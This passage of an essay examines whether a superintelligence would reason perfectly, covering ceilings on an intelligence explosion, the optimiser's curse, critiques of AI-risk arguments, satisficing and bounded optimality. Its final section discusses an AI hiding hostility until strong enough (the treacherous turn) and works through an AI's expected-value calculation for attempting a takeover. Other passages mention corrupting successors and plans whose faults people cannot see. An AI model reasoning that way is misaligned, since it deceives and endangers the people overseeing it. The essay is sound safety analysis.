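- **Hardware:** the best possible silicon chip may be far below the physical limits of computing.
- **Algorithms:** the best possible neural network may be far less intelligent than the best program that could run on the same hardware.
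- **Training data:** the available data may say little about many subjects, especially those that are hard to put into words.
- **The starting system:** flaws in the first AI may stall the process before it reaches any of the other ceilings.

A simple equation shows how rapid growth can end at such a ceiling:

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=kA-\frac{kA^2}{K}$$

Here *A* is the system's capability, *k* sets the speed of growth and *K* is the ceiling. While *A* is small, the last term hardly matters and growth is nearly exponential. As *A* approaches *K*, growth slows towards zero. If people scored 1 on this scale and *K* were 1,000, the system would end up far beyond them, even if a perfect reasoner would score a billion. (These numbers are only illustrative, since Ord stresses that there is no agreed scale for intelligence.)

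Ord also shows why growth is unlikely to become infinitely fast. In a model that Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1985, AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. Computing speed would become infinite after four years. But if each round of improvement had to take at least a month, a period Ord calls the generation time, computers would double in speed only six times in those four years, making them 64 times as fast.

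A measure of ability can rise without limit even when the success rate behind it cannot. A system that fails one task in 100 completes about 100 tasks per failure, and a system that fails one in a million completes about a million. For a system that never failed, this measure would be infinite, although its success rate would be 100%, compared with 99% for the first system. Ord makes a similar point about METR's time horizons. A system with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task METR tests, but it might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples.

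The main dangers Ord sees in an intelligence explosion do not depend on perfect reasoning. Faster progress would leave less time for safety research and for society to respond. A single AI with bad goals could deliberately corrupt all its successors, and a company a few months ahead of its rivals could gain an overwhelming lead. A low enough ceiling on AI ability would reduce these dangers, but one well above human ability might not.

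A ceiling on an intelligence explosion matters more to anyone who wants to trust the resulting system. Explosions that began with different systems or methods might stop at different levels, so we could not tell which mistakes a system still made just from knowing that an intelligence explosion had produced it.

### The optimiser's curse

A planner chooses the plan with the highest estimated value, which may not be the best plan. A plan can have a high estimate because it is good or because the planner has overrated it. The chosen plan therefore tends to turn out worse than estimated, an effect that the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named the optimiser's curse in 2006.

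Suppose every option is really worth 0, and the planner's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The planner will then choose the option it has overrated most.

| Number of options | Average estimated value of the chosen option | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 0 |

A wider search therefore leads to more disappointment unless the estimates also improve, but it can still be worthwhile. If the options' true values also vary, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the option chosen from ten has an average estimate of 2.2 and an average true value of 1.1. With 1,000 options, these averages rise to 4.6 and 2.3, so the disappointment and the true value both about double. A planner that knew how large its errors usually were could avoid disappointment on average by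 halving all its estimates.

This correction is much harder when a few options have unusual errors. Suppose one plan in 1,000 would be disastrous, but the system mistakenly rates it above all the others. A search through ten plans has a 1% chance of including such a plan, but a search through 1,000 has a 63% chance. To keep the risk at 1% while searching a million plans, the system could make this mistake on only about one plan in 100 million.

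A superintelligence would probably evaluate plans much better than people do, but it would also consider far more of them, including strange ones that nobody had tried. It could make fewer errors per plan than a human planner and still be more likely to choose a disastrous one. The same can happen when the system looks for plans that people will approve, because the plan they like best out of a million may be the one whose faults are hardest to see.

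### Whether a dangerous system must think itself infallible

Some critics argue that the usual examples describe a system too foolish to be superintelligent. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), Richard Loosemore discusses an AI that is told to make people happy and decides to put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a chemical involved in the brain's reward system. The AI would know that almost everyone objected, including the people who wrote its instructions, and that its designers could have made mistakes.

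Loosemore argues that the AI would go ahead only if it treated its own conclusions as certainly correct. He calls this the doctrine of logical infallibility. In his view, a system that ignored such strong evidence of a mistake would make similar blunders elsewhere and never become intelligent enough to be a threat.

The usual reply is that the AI may know that its makers meant something else and not care. If its goal is to do what they intended, their objections are evidence that it has made a mistake, but if its goal is to raise dopamine levels, they are only an obstacle. Similarly, people can know that sexual desire evolved because it led to reproduction and still use contraception. The AI also need not be certain of a conclusion to act on it, just as surgeons operate even though they know they could be wrong.

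This reply rebuts the claim that the scenario is incoherent, but it assumes the AI has ended up with the wrong goal. Loosemore's argument is stronger for systems whose goal includes following people's intentions. Such a system should ask for clarification when everyone objects, and it is more likely to do so if it knows it can misunderstand instructions.

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon make a different objection in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2021). In their reconstruction, the standard argument for existential risk from AI has two premises. The first is that AI may become superintelligent, at which point people lose control of it, and the second is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. They argue that the first premise requires general intelligence, which includes thinking about which goals to pursue, while the second requires only instrumental intelligence, the ability to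 find means to a given end. The conclusion does not follow if "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises, and they argue that at least one premise is false if the meaning stays the same. They accept that instrumental AI could still do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

Bostrom's defenders can use the instrumental sense in both premises. A system would need to be better than people at prediction, planning and persuasion to take control from them, but it would not obviously need to question its final goal. Even if it did, it might judge any proposed change by how many paperclips would result. Müller and Cannon need to show that any system that greatly surpassed people in science and strategy would also be willing to revise its goals. Bostrom also allows that an agent might be an excellent planner and still lack a faculty it needs to understand moral facts.

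### Mistakes at the limits of ability

The essay *Superintelligent AI Will Make Mistakes* argues that agents learn new skills largely through trial and error. A superintelligence would find many human problems easy, but it would then attempt harder ones and sometimes fail. The author still considers this dangerous, because a system that could easily defeat humanity on purpose might instead destroy it by accident, for example in an advanced physics experiment.

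*Don't cut yourself on the jagged frontier*, a dialogue on LessWrong, imagines a similar accident. An AI called MegaBrain invents a reactor that gets clean energy from tiny black holes, but does not realise that some of them will eventually escape and consume the Earth. One character objects that a superintelligence is by definition better than people at everything, so it would not be brilliant in some ways and foolish in others.

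The definition does not rule out the accident. People have never had to be wise enough to manage a black-hole reactor, because they cannot build one. MegaBrain could be much wiser than any person and still not be wise enough to manage its own inventions.

One reply to the essay on mistakes is that errors at the highest level do little to reduce a large advantage. Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's last theorem contained a serious gap, but such mistakes do not help chimpanzees in a conflict with humans. The essay's author agrees that people probably could not recognise a superintelligence's errors in time to exploit them.

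Another critic expects mistakes to almost disappear at very high levels of intelligence, because the system could test its ideas in simulations. A simulation of a gas may contain a million molecules, but if they are all identical, the system only has to learn the properties of one. It could then build up from molecules to cells, and from cells to people. This might greatly reduce the data it needed. But each level takes more computing power, and small errors at one level can grow at the next. The critic also admits that a system could not safely simulate a more intelligent successor, because running the simulation would amount to building the successor.

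Kendiukhov argues in *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* that the AI safety community pays too little attention to disasters that involve very little competence. One reason they deserve more attention is that humanity's response to the threat may be extremely incompetent. If a company gave an AI access to everything and ignored the alarms, the AI could do enormous harm without a brilliant plan.

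### Hopes that depend on finding the best solution

Hopes for superintelligence can rest on the same assumption as fears about it. Some people favour expanding AI quickly, despite the energy it uses, because they expect a superintelligence to solve climate change later. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?*, a draft book chapter on Stellenbosch University's website, argues that this is a bad gamble.

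The chapter distinguishes a maximally intelligent system, which could perhaps solve any problem that has a solution, from a more limited one. It gives three reasons not to count on the maximal system. Nobody knows how to build it or how to reach it from today's AI, and it would need so much computing power and time that its answers might come too late.

A more limited system could work on human timescales, but it might lack an ability that the problem requires. The chapter rejects the idea that intelligence lies on a single scale. Bats, bees and people have different abilities that suit different lives, so a system could surpass people in many ways and still be unable to solve a particular problem. Its designers might also unknowingly leave out the ability it needed.

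Problems such as poverty and climate change are hard to solve partly because many people would have to act against their short-term interests. A solution would have to work, be morally acceptable to everyone affected and arrive in time. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* points out that there may be no such solution. It also argues that a system able to find solutions people have missed would need considerable freedom to set its own goals, and might then choose goals that are bad for people.

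The chapter is too pessimistic in places. Much of its evidence about the weaknesses of AI comes from 2023 or earlier, and a limited system could be very useful without solving all of climate change, for example by designing a cheaper battery. Whether it is worth developing AI faster in the hope of a solution depends on several probabilities. Suppose that faster development is certain to cause 1 unit of climate damage, and that a successful solution would prevent 20. If the system has a 30% chance of arriving in time, a 40% chance of then finding a solution and a 30% chance of then persuading governments to adopt it, the expected benefit is 0.72 units, which is less than the damage. If each chance is 40%, the expected benefit is 1.28 units, which is more than the damage. People who assume that a superintelligence would find and carry out the best solution in effect set the last two chances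 at 100%.

### Satisficing and bounded optimality

Economists and computer scientists have long had ways to describe good reasoning without assuming it is perfect. In the 1950s Herbert Simon proposed that people often "satisfice", meaning they look for an option that is good enough and then stop.

Suppose a buyer scores flats from 0 to 100, the scores are spread evenly, and each viewing lowers the buyer's total by 1 point. A buyer who accepts the first flat that scores at least 86 needs about seven viewings and gets a flat worth about 93, for a total of about 86. A buyer who insists on seeing 100 flats finds one worth about 99 but loses 100 points to viewings. The first buyer usually misses the best flat but does much better overall.

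In 1995 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a standard called bounded optimality. It asks which program would do best on a particular machine:

$$\ell^{*}=\arg\max_{\ell\in L_M}V(\ell,M,E)$$

Here *M* is the machine, *L_M* is the set of programs it can run, and *V* is the expected performance of program *ℓ* on that machine in the environments *E*. The bounded-optimal program is the one in *L_M* with the highest *V*.

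For example, suppose a storm surge will reach a city's flood gates in 30 minutes. On the city's computer, an exact method would take an hour to find the best setting for the gates, while a rule of thumb takes one minute and gives 90% of the best possible protection. The rule of thumb is the better program on this computer. A program that starts with the same answer and improves it until the surge arrives might be better still. On a computer ten times as fast, the exact method would finish in six minutes and be the best choice.

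Bounded optimality, which means running the best possible program for a given machine, is a more realistic ideal for a superintelligence than perfect reasoning, because it allows for mistakes on problems that are rare or take a lot of computation to solve. But training may not find the best program, so a real system could fall well short of bounded optimality and still be far better than people.

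These standards do not make a system safe. If a satisficer at the fork chose at random among all the outcomes that were good enough, it would still go right three times in four under the same exchangeable rewards, provided at least one outcome was good enough. The order in which it checks outcomes matters as well as how good they must be. If it checked the left outcome first and had a 50% chance of finding it good enough, it would go left at least half the time.

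Bostrom also doubts that a modest goal would be enough. An AI that only had to make a million paperclips could never be certain that it had counted them correctly. If it kept trying to increase the probability of success, it might use ever more resources to check its count. A satisficer would stop once it was confident enough, but designers would have to make sure that the AI worked this way.

### How fallibility changes the risks

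A hostile AI may be less dangerous if it can make mistakes. It may reveal its intentions too early, or fail in a way that lets people find and correct its goals. If it knows it makes mistakes, it may also avoid a conflict it could lose. But a cautious AI can also hide its hostility until it is strong enough to win, which Bostrom calls the treacherous turn.

Overconfidence has the opposite effect. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 1 and a failed one at −5. If it believes it has a 90% chance of success, the expected value of trying is +0.4, so it goes ahead. If its real chance is only 30%, the expected value is −3.2, and a well-calibrated system would have waited. The failed attempt might alert people to the danger, but it could also kill many of them.

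If a system has good goals, its errors mostly add to the risk. It could misunderstand what people want, release a technology whose dangers it had not foreseen, or build a more capable successor with different goals. In the last case, it would have failed to align its successor, even though its human designers had managed to align it.

Developers can correct many errors after small failures, but only those they notice, so the errors that remain in a very capable system may be the ones people are least able to recognise. A mistake in a trial of a new battery may destroy one laboratory, but once a technology is in use around the world, a mistake may leave nobody able to correct it.
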